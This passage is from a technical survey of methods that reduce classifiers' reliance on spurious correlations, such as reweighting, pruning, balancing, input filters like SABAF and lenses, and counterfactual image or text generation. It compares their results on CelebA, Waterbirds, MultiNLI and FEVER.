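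The method rests on two observations. The first is that a spurious correlation does harm only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. When 99% of the digits in Colored MNIST had their usual colour, a network trained to recognise digits scored 50.3% on an unbiased test set, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colours in the same images scored 99.97%, although it could have used the digits as a shortcut. The second observation is that, in the harmful case, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly falls to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rises before it falls.

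The first network exaggerates this early phase. It trains on the generalised cross-entropy loss,

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is again the probability given to the correct label and q is 0.7. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. An example with p = 0.9 therefore keeps 93% of its usual influence on the network, and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network goes on practising what it already gets right, which early in training is mostly the shortcut. When Nam and colleagues used the ordinary loss for the first network, the second scored 49.9% on Colored MNIST, no better than without the method. With the generalised loss it scored 74.0%.

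The second network trains at the same time, on ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

W = L(biased) / (L(biased) + L(debiased))

where the two L's are the losses of the first and second networks on that example. Take a blond woman, who is bias-aligned, and a blond man, who is bias-conflicting. Suppose the first network gives "blond" a probability of 0.9 for her and 0.1 for him, while the second network, early in its training, gives 0.6 for both.

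| | Loss of first network | Loss of second network | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | −log 0.9 = 0.105 | −log 0.6 = 0.511 | 0.105 / 0.616 = 0.17 |
| Blond man | −log 0.1 = 2.303 | −log 0.6 = 0.511 | 2.303 / 2.814 = 0.82 |

The man counts almost five times as much as the woman. If every blond man and blond woman in CelebA had these weights, men would account for 22% of the total weight on blond people, compared with 6% of the photographs of them. This correction is substantial but well short of balance, and it changes during training because both losses change.

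### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reduces the idea to two steps. It first trains an ordinary classifier for a few passes through the data and lists the training examples that classifier gets wrong. It then trains a new classifier on a dataset in which each listed example appears λ times and every other example once. The first training run has to stop early, because if the classifier memorised the training data the list would be empty.

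On CelebA, the list included 94.7% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of it. Blond women appeared at 5.4 times their rate in the dataset, so they filled about three quarters of the list. They are bias-aligned, so a list of the shortcut's failures should not contain them. Liu and colleagues suspect that they appear because blond hair is rare, so a half-trained classifier leans towards "not blond" and makes mistakes on blond people of both sexes. Non-blond women, the large bias-conflicting group, hardly appeared.

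Part of the method's effect on CelebA may therefore come from balancing the hair colours. Experiments on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of birds onto land or water backgrounds, support this reading. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, even though the background matches the label in those pictures. Swapping each listed picture for a random one from the same group made almost no difference (86.0%). The list seems to work by giving each group roughly the right amount of weight, regardless of which pictures from the group are on it.

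Liu and colleagues also tried refreshing the list of errors during the second training. Re-scoring helps AFLite, but here refreshing more often lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 88.6% with a refresh every fifty passes to 77.1% with one every ten. This is probably because the refreshed list contains the errors of the final classifier, which relies on the shortcut less than the first one did.

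### Average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked whether such methods do better than simply balancing the data. They balanced the groups either by cutting each group to the size of the smallest or by sampling so that every group came up equally often in training. They also tried balancing only the target labels, which doesn't require labels for the shortcut.

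The table gives both papers' results on the hair-colour task in CelebA. Group DRO, included for comparison, uses shortcut labels to keep shifting weight towards whichever group has the highest loss. REPAIR is missing because Li and Vasconcelos did not test it on CelebA.

| Method | Group labels for training | Average, Liu and colleagues | Worst group, Liu and colleagues | Worst group, Idrissi and colleagues |
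|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 95.6% | 47.2% | 79.7% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 85.1% | 77.2% | – |
| Just Train Twice | No | 88.0% | 81.1% | 75.6% |
| Hair colours sampled equally | No | – | – | 82.9% |
| Groups sampled equally | Yes | – | – | 84.3% |
| Groups cut to equal size | Yes | – | – | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 92.9% | 88.9% | 86.9% |

All of these results, including those in the rows marked "No", used group labels for tuning. Both teams chose settings such as the learning rate by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing the sex of the people in it. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6% for Just Train Twice and from 77.2% to 24.4% for Learning from Failure. Both are below the 47.2% for ordinary training tuned with group labels.

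Tuning may not require many labels. Just Train Twice reached 82.2% with a validation set of only 993 images. If that set had the same mix as the training data, though, only eight or nine of its images showed blond men, so the result may be partly luck.

The papers' results differ most for ordinary training. Both papers tuned it for worst-group accuracy, but it scored 47.2% in one and 79.7% in the other. Idrissi and colleagues may have got the higher score by searching more widely. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, and their best ordinary run on CelebA used strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Just Train Twice did no better than this stronger baseline on CelebA, and its results had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across repeated runs. A simpler method, sampling blond and non-blond people equally often, did at least as well, which fits the large number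 of blond women on the error list.

In their own CelebA test, Nam and colleagues instead measured the average of the four groups' accuracies. It was 70.3% for ordinary training, 84.2% for Learning from Failure and 85.4% for group DRO.

### Why deleting can work better than reweighting

Cutting the groups to equal size leaves only 5,548 CelebA images, yet it did about as well as sampling the groups equally from the full dataset. Cutting was also easier to tune. When Idrissi and colleagues selected only from models trained without early stopping or strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 12 points for equal sampling and by 1.5 points for cutting.

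The theory of linear classifiers offers an explanation. When a straight boundary can separate the labels perfectly, logistic regression without such restraint converges to the boundary with the widest margin, and only the examples closest to that boundary determine where it lies. Counting one of these examples fifty times does not move the boundary, but deleting it can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, cutting the groups to equal size lowers the worst group's error for widest-margin classifiers on heavy-tailed data, meaning data with many extreme values. Roughly, this is because a large group contains more extreme points than a small one, and these push the boundary towards the small group.

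Balancing wastes data when the shortcut affects few examples. In MultiNLI, only 7% of the training pairs contain the usual shortcut, a negation word in the hypothesis. Cutting all six combinations of label and negation to equal size leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Worst-group accuracy was 68.9% with this method, 67.6% with ordinary training and 78.0% with group DRO, which keeps all the data.

### z-filtering for language inference

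Where people can list the suspicious features in advance, a statistical test can replace the weak classifier. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, listed single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. None of these should predict the label by itself. For a feature that occurs in n examples, a share p of which have a given label, they compute

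z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where p₀ is 1/3, the share that each of the three labels would have if the feature carried no information. A word that occurs in 300 hypotheses, 60% of them contradictions, has a z of 9.8 for contradiction. With the same 60% in only 15 hypotheses, z is 2.2, because a small sample can easily be lopsided by chance.

z-filtering builds up a new dataset batch by batch. Before each batch, it computes z for every feature on the examples accepted so far and lists the k highest-scoring features for each label. It then rejects any new example with a feature on its own label's list. The lists change as the dataset grows, which should help with the difficulty that Gururangan and colleagues saw in deleting every contradiction that contains "no". If "no" began to point towards the neutral label, it could move onto the neutral list, and the filter would start rejecting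 neutral pairs instead.

Wu and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to write new SNLI pairs, but z-filtering rejected about 85% of them. They then retrained GPT-2 to avoid the listed features, combined its filtered output with SNLI in different ways, and trained the language model BERT on the resulting datasets. The hard test set is the one Gururangan and colleagues made from SNLI.

| Training data | Full SNLI test set | Hard test set |
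|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Original SNLI plus filtered new pairs | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Filtered SNLI plus filtered new pairs | 88.1% | 82.8% |

Adding new pairs to SNLI without removing any of the original ones produced more than half of the gain on the hard test set. Removing the rejected pairs as well raised accuracy on that set by another point but lowered it by more than two points on the full test set. On HANS, BERT scored 54.4% after training on ordinary MultiNLI, 62.6% with new pairs added, and 67.7% with the rejected pairs also removed, though scores varied widely between runs. Because every modified version includes new pairs, these results do not isolate the effect of z-filtering.

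### Deleting the hard examples

The weighting methods and AFLite both favour hard examples. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) does nearly the reverse, deleting examples that have the shortcut and whose real content is hard to learn.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the unaltered photographs and scored each one's difficulty by how far the network's predicted probabilities were from the correct answer early in training. They then drew a line through 100 images of one class, 2% of that class, and trained a new network. At test time, they drew the same line through images of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first. The network misclassified almost all of these test images when the line had been on the 100 hardest training images, and almost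 none when it had been on the 100 easiest.

The training curves suggest why. When the line was on easy images, the network used it for the first few passes, then stopped as it learned the content, which was enough to reduce the loss on its own. On hard images, the content helps little, so the line remains the quickest way to reduce the loss.

The same thing happened with photographs from CelebA, where the task was to classify sex and the shortcut was eyeglasses. In the training set, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. Deleting the hardest-to-classify 10% of the photographs of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Deleting up to 97% of those photographs, starting with the easiest, did not improve it.

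Choosing those photographs requires knowing who wears glasses, but Mulchandani and Kim found a method that needs no shortcut labels. They deleted a small share of the photographs, taking the hardest of each sex, with or without glasses. Because the men with glasses were spread evenly across all levels of difficulty, this removed the harmful photographs as well, and it too reduced reliance on the shortcut.

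This version fails on Waterbirds, where about 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. The background is such a strong cue that nearly all pictures with the usual background look easy, and the hard ones are mainly waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Deleting those would strengthen the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels for both training and tuning, and deleted the hardest pictures only from the bias-aligned groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% with ordinary training to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. That was the best worst-group figure in their comparison, narrowly ahead of the 90.2% reached by retraining the last layer of an ordinary network on group-balanced data. Retraining the last layer also gave an average of 97.0%, which makes it a much better choice for most purposes. On MultiNLI, their method reached 75.9%,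 below the 77.7% they list for group DRO.

### When to remove easy examples and when to remove hard ones

Difficulty scores come from research on coresets, small subsets meant to replace a full training set so that training takes less computation. That research usually aims for high average accuracy, and even for that goal, the best choice of examples depends on how much data remains. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), dropping the highest-scoring examples, which are often noisy or mislabelled, improved results on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the data was removed, but not when 50% was removed.

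Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a coreset affects a model's reliance on shortcuts. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang et al., 2025) tested five difficulty and similarity scores with five selection rules on ten image and text datasets. Coresets that gave similar average accuracy differed widely in worst-group accuracy, depending on the score, the rule and the size of the subset. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) likewise found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

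Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for when a difficulty score reflects the shortcut instead of the content. Let α be the share of bias-aligned examples, and let β(s) and β(c) be the strengths of the shortcut and of the real content as signals for the network. In a simplified model of training, if

β(s) × (2α − 1) > β(c)

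then for some time early on every bias-aligned example has an expected loss below log 2, the loss of a coin toss, and every bias-conflicting example has one above it. How hard the content is makes no difference to which side an example falls on. With 95% of examples bias-aligned, the shortcut only has to be 1.1 times as strong as the content. With 60%, it has to be five times as strong.

When the condition holds, as it seems to on Waterbirds, the easy examples are the bias-aligned ones. Deleting or down-weighting them weakens the correlation, while deleting hard examples removes the ones that contradict it. When the shortcut is weak or rare, like the eyeglasses, difficulty mostly reflects content. The few examples that teach the shortcut are then among the hardest, so deleting easy examples keeps them and deleting the hardest removes them. Label noise is another reason to remove hard examples,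 since Just Train Twice is likely to put a mislabelled photograph on its error list and then give it extra weight.

Without shortcut labels, people often don't know which case applies. Fazla and Hashemi try to solve this by scoring the shortcut and the content separately. They train a first network that gives extra weight to low-loss examples, so that it learns mainly the shortcut, and then freeze it. They then train a second network with the log of the first one's predictions added to its own output. Where the first network is already right, little loss remains, so the second has to learn from what the shortcut does not explain. The loss an example accumulates in the first stage measures how hard its shortcut is to learn, and the loss it accumulates in the second stage measures how hard its content is to learn.

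They use both scores to select informative examples with and without the shortcut. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%, ahead of methods that use group labels. This is among the strongest recent results for a filter that selects examples without group labels, although the 11.33% figure does not cover hair colour in CelebA.

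## Rewriting each image or text to take the shortcut out

An input-level filter for CelebA alters every photograph instead of choosing which ones to keep. Ideally, the altered image preserves the person's hair, pose and expression but hides their sex. The SABAF filter of Li and colleagues does this with a network that outputs an image the same size as its input, so an ordinary classifier can train on the results without modification.

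SABAF's filter uses labels for the shortcut to learn what to remove. Filters without such labels have to target whatever makes a task easy, so they are more likely to remove real content.

### One face through the filter

A photograph of a blond woman at 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. SABAF's encoder passes the image through five layers, each of which halves the height and width, and produces a code of 50,176 numbers. The decoder turns a code back into an image, but also takes a value for the person's sex as a separate input.

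SABAF runs the decoder twice on the same code. One run uses the true value, "woman", and produces the reconstruction, which should match the original photograph. The other uses a neutral value and produces the filtered image. The neutral value for sex is an even split between the two categories, and for Colored MNIST it is one fixed colour for all digits.

The decoder receives the person's sex separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. If the code leaves out sex but keeps everything else, switching to the neutral value should change only the signs of sex and leave the blond hair alone. But an ordinary encoder would keep signs of sex in the code, such as a jawline or make-up, because they help the decoder redraw the face. There is also no photograph labelled "half man, half woman" for the decoder to imitate. The training losses have to address both problems.

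### What each loss does

The mutual information loss keeps sex out of the code. A small network, T, gives a score to any pairing of a code with a sex. Real pairs match each code with that person's own sex, while shuffled pairs match it with the sex of a randomly chosen person. The loss is

L(mi) = max over T of [ average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs) ]

If T is flexible enough, this equals I(Z;A), where Z is now the encoder's code. Suppose that half of the people are women, that the codes reveal sex perfectly, and that T gives 2 to a correct pairing and −2 to an incorrect one. The average of T over real pairs is 2. Half of the shuffled pairs are correct by chance, so the average of e^T over them is 3.76, and its logarithm is 1.32. The difference is 0.68 nats, just under the true value of 0.69 nats, which is the entropy of a fair coin toss. If the codes revealed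 nothing, shuffling would make no difference, and no T could give an estimate above zero. If T fails to detect some of the information about sex in the codes, the estimate is too low, so a small loss does not prove that the codes contain none.

The attribute loss makes the decoder act on the value it receives. Another network, the regressor R, learns to recognise sex in the reconstructions. The loss is

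L(pred) = CE(R(reconstruction), true sex) + CE(R(filtered image), even split)

where CE is the cross-entropy. It penalises the filter when R misjudges a reconstruction, and also when R is confident about a filtered image. If R gives a filtered face a 90% probability of being a woman's, the second term is 1.20. At 50% it reaches its minimum of 0.69.

The reconstruction loss, L(rec), is the average absolute difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction (an L1 loss). It forces the code to keep the details of the face. Li and colleagues consider this loss too strict for the filtered image. A filtered image that matched the original at every pixel would still show the person's sex.

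For the filtered images they use a critic, D, taken from the Wasserstein GAN. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains an image generator against a network that learns to tell its images from real ones. Here D gives every image a score and trains to widen the gap between original photographs and filtered ones, while the filter trains to close it:

L(adv) = max over D of [ average of D over originals − average of D over filtered images ]

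D could widen the gap without limit by scaling up all its scores, so a penalty restricts how much its score can change between similar images. Under that restriction, the gap measures the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one collection of images would have to move to turn into the other.

The critic compares whole collections of faces, not each filtered face with its original. This particular woman stays blond mainly because both outputs share the same code. The critic also works slightly against the attribute loss, because real photographs show people's sex and a collection of ambiguous faces cannot match them exactly.

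### Where the adversaries are, and the two stages of training

The complete loss for the encoder and decoder on CelebA is

L = L(adv) + 50 × L(mi) + 50 × L(pred) + 100 × L(rec)

Training alternates between updating T, R and D and updating the encoder and decoder. T and D are true adversaries because each trains to increase a quantity that the filter trains to decrease. R is a weaker adversary because it trains only on reconstructions, where the filter's loss also rewards correct predictions by R, and never on filtered images labelled with the person's true sex. The filter can therefore meet its objective for R by hiding the signs that R has learned to use and leaving others in place. A new classifier trained on filtered faces can still recognise sex in most of them.

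Once the filter is trained, Li and colleagues freeze it, pass the whole training set through it, and train an ordinary classifier, ResNet-18, to predict hair colour from the filtered images. Training the filter took about 26 hours on one consumer graphics card. Training each classifier took nearly seven hours, compared with a little over five on unfiltered photographs.

None of the four losses uses hair colour or any other target label. Training SABAF requires only sex labels for the people in the photographs, so the same filter can serve classifiers for many different tasks. It was tested on 23, including hair and smile classification, so the 26 hours average just over one hour per task.

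The filter can also train on faces without hair-colour labels. Li and colleagues added either FFHQ, another collection of face photographs, or artificially generated faces. These extra faces matter most for the extreme version of CelebA, which has only bias-aligned photographs. The filter cannot learn from those alone that hair colour and sex can vary separately, so it may treat blond hair as another sign of being a woman.

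A "neutral" image looks different for each shortcut. On IMDB, where the shortcut is age, the filter blurs faces and adds wrinkles to young ones, which makes the age groups look more alike. Some IMDB photographs show several faces or none, which lowers the quality of the filtered images. On Waterbirds, the filter turns land backgrounds bluish, and it blurs water backgrounds and gives them a leafy texture.

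The method also works on inputs other than images. For the Adult census data, the encoder compresses each record from 108 numbers to ten. For CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, Li and colleagues adapted the same small network to sequences of up to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). The shortcut in this dataset is the mention of a demographic group, and the filter removes words associated with such groups.

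### Lenses for shortcuts that nobody has labelled

SABAF can't remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) proposed a filter, called a lens, that needs no description of the shortcut. They developed it for pretext tasks, which prepare a network for other tasks by training it on automatically generated labels. In one pretext task, the computer rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. The task is meant to teach the network what objects look like, but if a photograph has a watermark, the network can work out the angle from the letters instead.

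The lens is a small network that sits in front of the main one and makes slight changes to each image. The main network trains to lower its loss on the pretext task, and the lens trains on

L(lens) = −L(task) + λ × (squared pixel differences between input and output)

The first term rewards the lens for making the task harder, and the second penalises it for altering the image. Minderer and colleagues assume that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest for an adversary to find and remove.

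They tested this assumption by adding one of two shortcuts to CIFAR-10 images: a small arrow in the corner, or a slight shift between the colour channels, similar to the colour fringes that cameras produce. Both revealed an image's orientation. They pretrained a network to predict rotation, froze it, and measured how well its features supported object classification. Accuracy was 81.8% with clean images. It fell to 17.8% with the arrow and 19.3% with the colour shift, and adding the lens raised it to 76.8% and 73.5%, respectively.

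Gains on ImageNet without planted shortcuts were much smaller, ranging from 1.8 percentage points on a task about the position of image patches to 3.7 points on a jigsaw task. Comparing images before and after the lens also showed what each pretext task relied on. For rotation, the lens hid text and watermarks, and for the patch task it altered the colour fringes along sharp edges. Researchers had already found both shortcuts by hand, so this is good evidence that the lens finds the kind of feature it should.

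### What stops a lens from erasing the real content

A lens trained only on the first loss term would do best by painting every image grey. Minderer and colleagues limit the lens through its size, about 3.9 million parameters against 23.5 million for the main network, and through λ, but neither restricts it to changing artefacts. In a picture of a dog, the lens altered the eyes and nose even with λ at 2,560, and at 320 it altered the legs as well. A dog's face makes it easy to tell which way up the picture is, but a dog classifier also needs the face.

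On most tasks, the main network trains on both the altered and the unaltered image, and later classifiers get the features of both side by side, so they can still use information that the alteration removed. This suits general-purpose features, whose future use is unknown. It would be a poor way to protect a particular classifier from a watermark, because the unaltered image still contains the watermark.

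The penalty also determines which shortcuts the lens can remove. When it is based on squared pixel differences, even a small colour change across the whole image incurs a large penalty. Minderer and colleagues found that their lens could replace some hand-designed preprocessing but not the step that standardises colours, probably for this reason.

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens to ordinary classification, where the labels are the target labels and the shortcut may be a logo or a hospital's marker on an X-ray. They split the lens into two networks. An attention network produces a mask A, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a replacement network R (unrelated to SABAF's regressor) produces new content. The output is

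I′ = A × R + (1 − A) × I

so pixels with a mask value of 0 stay exactly as they were. The penalty depends only on the area of the mask:

L(repr) = max(ρ, average of A) − ρ

The lens can repaint a share ρ of the image without penalty. On CIFAR-10, ρ was 2.5%, or about 26 of the 1,024 pixels. Any share above ρ is penalized with a weight of 15, so repainting a tenth of the image adds a penalty of 15 × (0.1 − 0.025) = 1.125, which is worthwhile only if it raises the classifier's loss by more than that amount. The method assumes that shortcuts are small and real features are large, so the lens can cover a logo but would incur too large a penalty if it covered a whole bird.

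At first the training oscillated. Once the lens had removed a shortcut, the classifier stopped using it, so training no longer pushed the lens to remove it and the shortcut came back. Müller and colleagues stopped this by also giving the classifier an unaltered copy of each image, so that it kept using the shortcut.

They then trained classifiers on images with planted shortcuts and tested them on clean ones. The ImageNet task was to distinguish geese from pelicans in greyscale.

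| Planted shortcut | Accuracy without lens | Accuracy with lens |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| ImageNet, none | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recoloured the dots when only their colour mattered and painted over them when their position mattered. It did little harm when there was no shortcut. It worked least well on the watermark, which covers the whole image, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they have not dealt with global shortcuts such as backgrounds or lighting.

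The lens also needs a suitable value of ρ. In tests with the position dots, the best value was about the share of the image that the dot covered, and a much larger one let the lens damage the pictures. Finding the best value required clean test images, which didn't exist for a set of chest X-rays of healthy people and people with COVID-19 or pneumonia. Müller and colleagues had only heat maps to show the lens's effect on this set. The maps highlighted mostly text in the corners for a classifier trained without the lens, and more of the lungs for one trained with it. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that the diagnoses improved.

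A lens could not replace SABAF on CelebA. Signs of a person's sex are spread over the whole face, and the feature that best predicts hair colour is the hair. A lens trained against a hair-colour classifier would probably recolour the hair first, because nothing in its loss marks sex as the feature to remove.

### Adding images with the attribute flipped

Another approach is to add artificial photographs that break the correlation, such as pictures of blond men, and leave the originals unchanged rather than making every face neutral. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky did this in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020), using a GAN trained on CelebA. Their method is now known as GAN-Debiasing. The GAN turns any list of 512 random numbers, called a latent vector, into a face. They found one direction in the space of these vectors along which faces become more masculine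 or feminine, and another along which the target attribute changes.

In a dataset where most blond people are women, these directions overlap. Suppose, for simplicity, that each latent vector has two numbers, and that the blondness score is the first number while the femininity score is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The vector (1, 1) is a blond woman, with a blondness of 1 and a femininity of 1.4. Moving along the femininity direction until that score is −1.4 gives (−0.68, −1.24). This also makes the blondness negative, so the result is a dark-haired man, who fits the same correlation.

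Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore move only along the part of the direction that leaves the target score unchanged:

z′ = z − 2 × [ (w(g)·z + b(g)) / (1 − (w(g)·w(t))²) ] × [ w(g) − (w(g)·w(t)) w(t) ]

Here w(g) and w(t) are the directions for the protected attribute and the target, each of length 1, and b(g) is a constant. In the example, z′ is (1, −2.5). Blondness is still 1 and femininity is −1.4, so the face belongs to a blond man.

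This method needs target labels to find the direction that changes hair colour, so that it can hold hair colour fixed. Every new image also needs a target label before a classifier can train on it. Ramaswamy and colleagues took these labels from a classifier trained on the original data, which is likely to be less accurate on rare groups such as blond men. To reduce this problem, they gave both faces in a pair the label predicted for the face before flipping, because that face more often belongs to a common group. For each target attribute, they added 160,000 pairs to the 162,770 real photographs, so about two thirds of the training images were artificial. They used the same GAN for every task, but each task needed a new target direction, new labels and new images.

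GAN-Debiasing would fail if every blond person in the data were a woman, because the two directions would tend to coincide and the formula's divisor would approach zero. There would then be no way to change sex without changing hair. SABAF would have a similar difficulty, but unlike GAN-Debiasing, it can use extra faces without hair labels.

More recent methods use text-to-image models to edit real photographs. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) describes diffusion-driven balancing, which changes the target feature and keeps the shortcut. For example, it turns a dark-haired man into a blond man by repainting only his hair. The method first selects the photographs in each class with the lowest loss under an ordinary classifier, on the assumption that these are bias-aligned. A segmentation model then marks the hair,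 and the image generator Stable Diffusion fills in the marked area. The prompt includes an artificial word, tuned on 20 to 40 example images to represent the new class.

Many edits fail, so a pruning step follows. It discards an image if the ordinary classifier is still as confident in the old class as it usually is for that class, which suggests the edit changed too little. It also discards an image if the repainted area contributes too little to the classifier's score for the new class, since the edit may have changed something irrelevant. On CelebA, pruning removed 7,439 of 12,000 edited photographs of people who had not been blond, often because the person was bald or wore a hat. Worst-group accuracy was 85.8% with pruning and 81.7% without it, compared with 42.2% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%.

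Selecting images by loss does not suit CelebA very well. Of the 12,000 people who were not blond, 5,125 were women, and making a woman blond produces another bias-aligned picture. When group labels guided the selection, worst-group accuracy reached 87.1%. Even when they don't, the method still uses group labels for a validation set, and it uses target labels to choose, edit, prune and relabel images.

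*BiasEdit* (2026) also automates the search for the shortcut. A vision-language model lists attributes of each image, such as a crosswalk in a picture of a pedestrian, and a statistical test picks out those that depend on the class. A text-guided editor then changes both kinds of attribute to create bias-conflicting images. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, but the method still needs target labels because it tests the attributes against the classes.

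### Rewriting training sentences with RAZOR

Text is harder to adjust gradually than an image, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) uses a simple score to choose which sentences to rewrite, then rewrites them with a large language model. Its main example is FEVER, a dataset of claims that a passage from Wikipedia either supports or refutes. Refuted claims in FEVER often contain "not", as contradictions do in SNLI.

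RAZOR first describes each sentence by its surface features. Every word gets a weight that rises with its frequency in the sentence and falls with the number of sentences that contain it. RAZOR multiplies this weight by a list of numbers that encodes the word's position, then averages over the sentence to get a vector. The shortcut score of a sentence is

score = 1 − (average cosine similarity to all sentences with a different label)

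Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, so a high score means the sentence looks unlike those with other labels. This is a rough test for a shortcut, because the formula doesn't compare the sentence with others that share its label. An oddly worded sentence would therefore score high even if its wording had nothing to do with the label.

The language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, then writes several new versions of each high-scoring sentence, all of which must keep the original label. Suppose the evidence says that a film came out in 1994 and the claim is "The film did not come out in the 1990s". An acceptable version is "The film came out in the 1980s", which doesn't use the word "not" but which the evidence still refutes. In a separate session, the model checks each version against the evidence. The lowest-scoring version that passes replaces the original,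 so the dataset stays the same size. RAZOR repeats the scoring and rewriting until the surface features of the different labels are as similar as it can make them.

RAZOR doesn't need shortcut labels or a list of suspicious words, but it is target-specific because it needs target labels to compute the scores and to tell the language model which meaning to preserve. Training involves no adversary, since the score is a fixed formula that does not adapt to the rewritten text.

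In a sample of 500 claims, rewriting reduced occurrences of "no" and "not" by 36.2%, although RAZOR was not given negation as a target. On a version of the FEVER test set without the usual shortcuts, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.7% for BERT and from 67.0% to 69.2% for RoBERTa, with a spread of one to two points between runs. BERT trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI improved from 70.2% to 74.1%, with a spread of about three points.

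BERT's accuracy on SNLI's own test set also rose, from 91.7% to 93.2%. Removing shortcuts alone would normally lower accuracy on a test set that still contains them, so some of the benefit may come from cleaner or more varied wording. But the language model's writing does not explain all of it. When Yang and colleagues had the same model rewrite sentences chosen by their embeddings instead of their surface features, the resulting classifiers did worse on FEVER than those trained with RAZOR.

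## Filters with and without the task label, compared on CelebA and IMDB

RAZOR needs target labels, unlike the SABAF filter. How much a filter loses without them depends on how closely the shortcut and the target label are linked in the training data. If the link is perfect, target labels do not help, because removing the shortcut also removes the label. Li and colleagues proved a more general form of this statement.

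### A limit on every method

Their result is an inequality:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A)

Z is the set of features a classifier uses, Y is hair colour and A is sex. The information the features carry about hair colour is at most the information they carry about sex plus the uncertainty about hair colour that remains once sex is known. The proof takes three steps.

1. The pair (Y, A) contains Y, so the features share at least as much information with the pair as with Y alone: I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,A).
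2. Information about the pair splits into information about A and further information about Y once A is known: I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A).
3. Features cannot remove more uncertainty than there is, so I(Z;Y|A) ≤ H(Y|A). Substituting this into the second step gives the inequality.

Li and colleagues derive the same result in slightly more steps. The bound first appeared in their workshop paper, *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023).

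In the original CelebA training set, H(Y|A), the entropy of hair colour given sex, is 0.36 nats. To predict hair colour perfectly, a classifier would need features that carry all 0.42 nats of information about it. Features that carry no information about sex would therefore fall at least 0.06 nats short. This small gap exists because the label "blond" alone is evidence that the person is a woman.

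In the extreme version of CelebA, which keeps only the bias-aligned photographs, H(Y|A) is zero and the inequality becomes I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A). Features that contain no information about sex therefore contain none about hair colour, so a classifier that uses them can do no better than chance.

The bound is an upper limit on performance and doesn't predict how well a method will do. Ordinary training leaves plenty of information about sex in the features, which makes the limit high, but the classifier may still do badly because it learned to rely on sex. The bound also applies separately to each dataset. On an unbiased test set, sex gives no information about hair colour, so features can fully reveal hair colour without revealing sex.

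### Why extra faces help

The solution is to find more photographs, in which hair colour and sex vary separately. Li and colleagues call the source of such photographs a Universal distribution. They prove that a method can remove an attribute that determines the label and still reach the best possible accuracy only if such a distribution exists. One does exist here, because being blond and being a woman are different things, but the practical problem is labelling the photographs.

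Any method can use extra photographs labelled for both hair colour and sex. The SABAF filter can also use photographs labelled only for sex, which a target-specific method cannot use directly.

Without such photographs, the filter may erase blond hair as a sign of sex. When the training data includes some blond men and many dark-haired women, hair color predicts sex less well than the jawline does, so the filter can remove signs of sex without erasing hair color. The filter then processes the biased photographs, and the classifier trains on the results.

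The inequality still holds for those filtered photographs. Within that set, blond hair still implies that the person is a woman. But the remaining clue is the hair itself, and relying on it does no harm when the link between hair color and sex doesn't hold in the test set.

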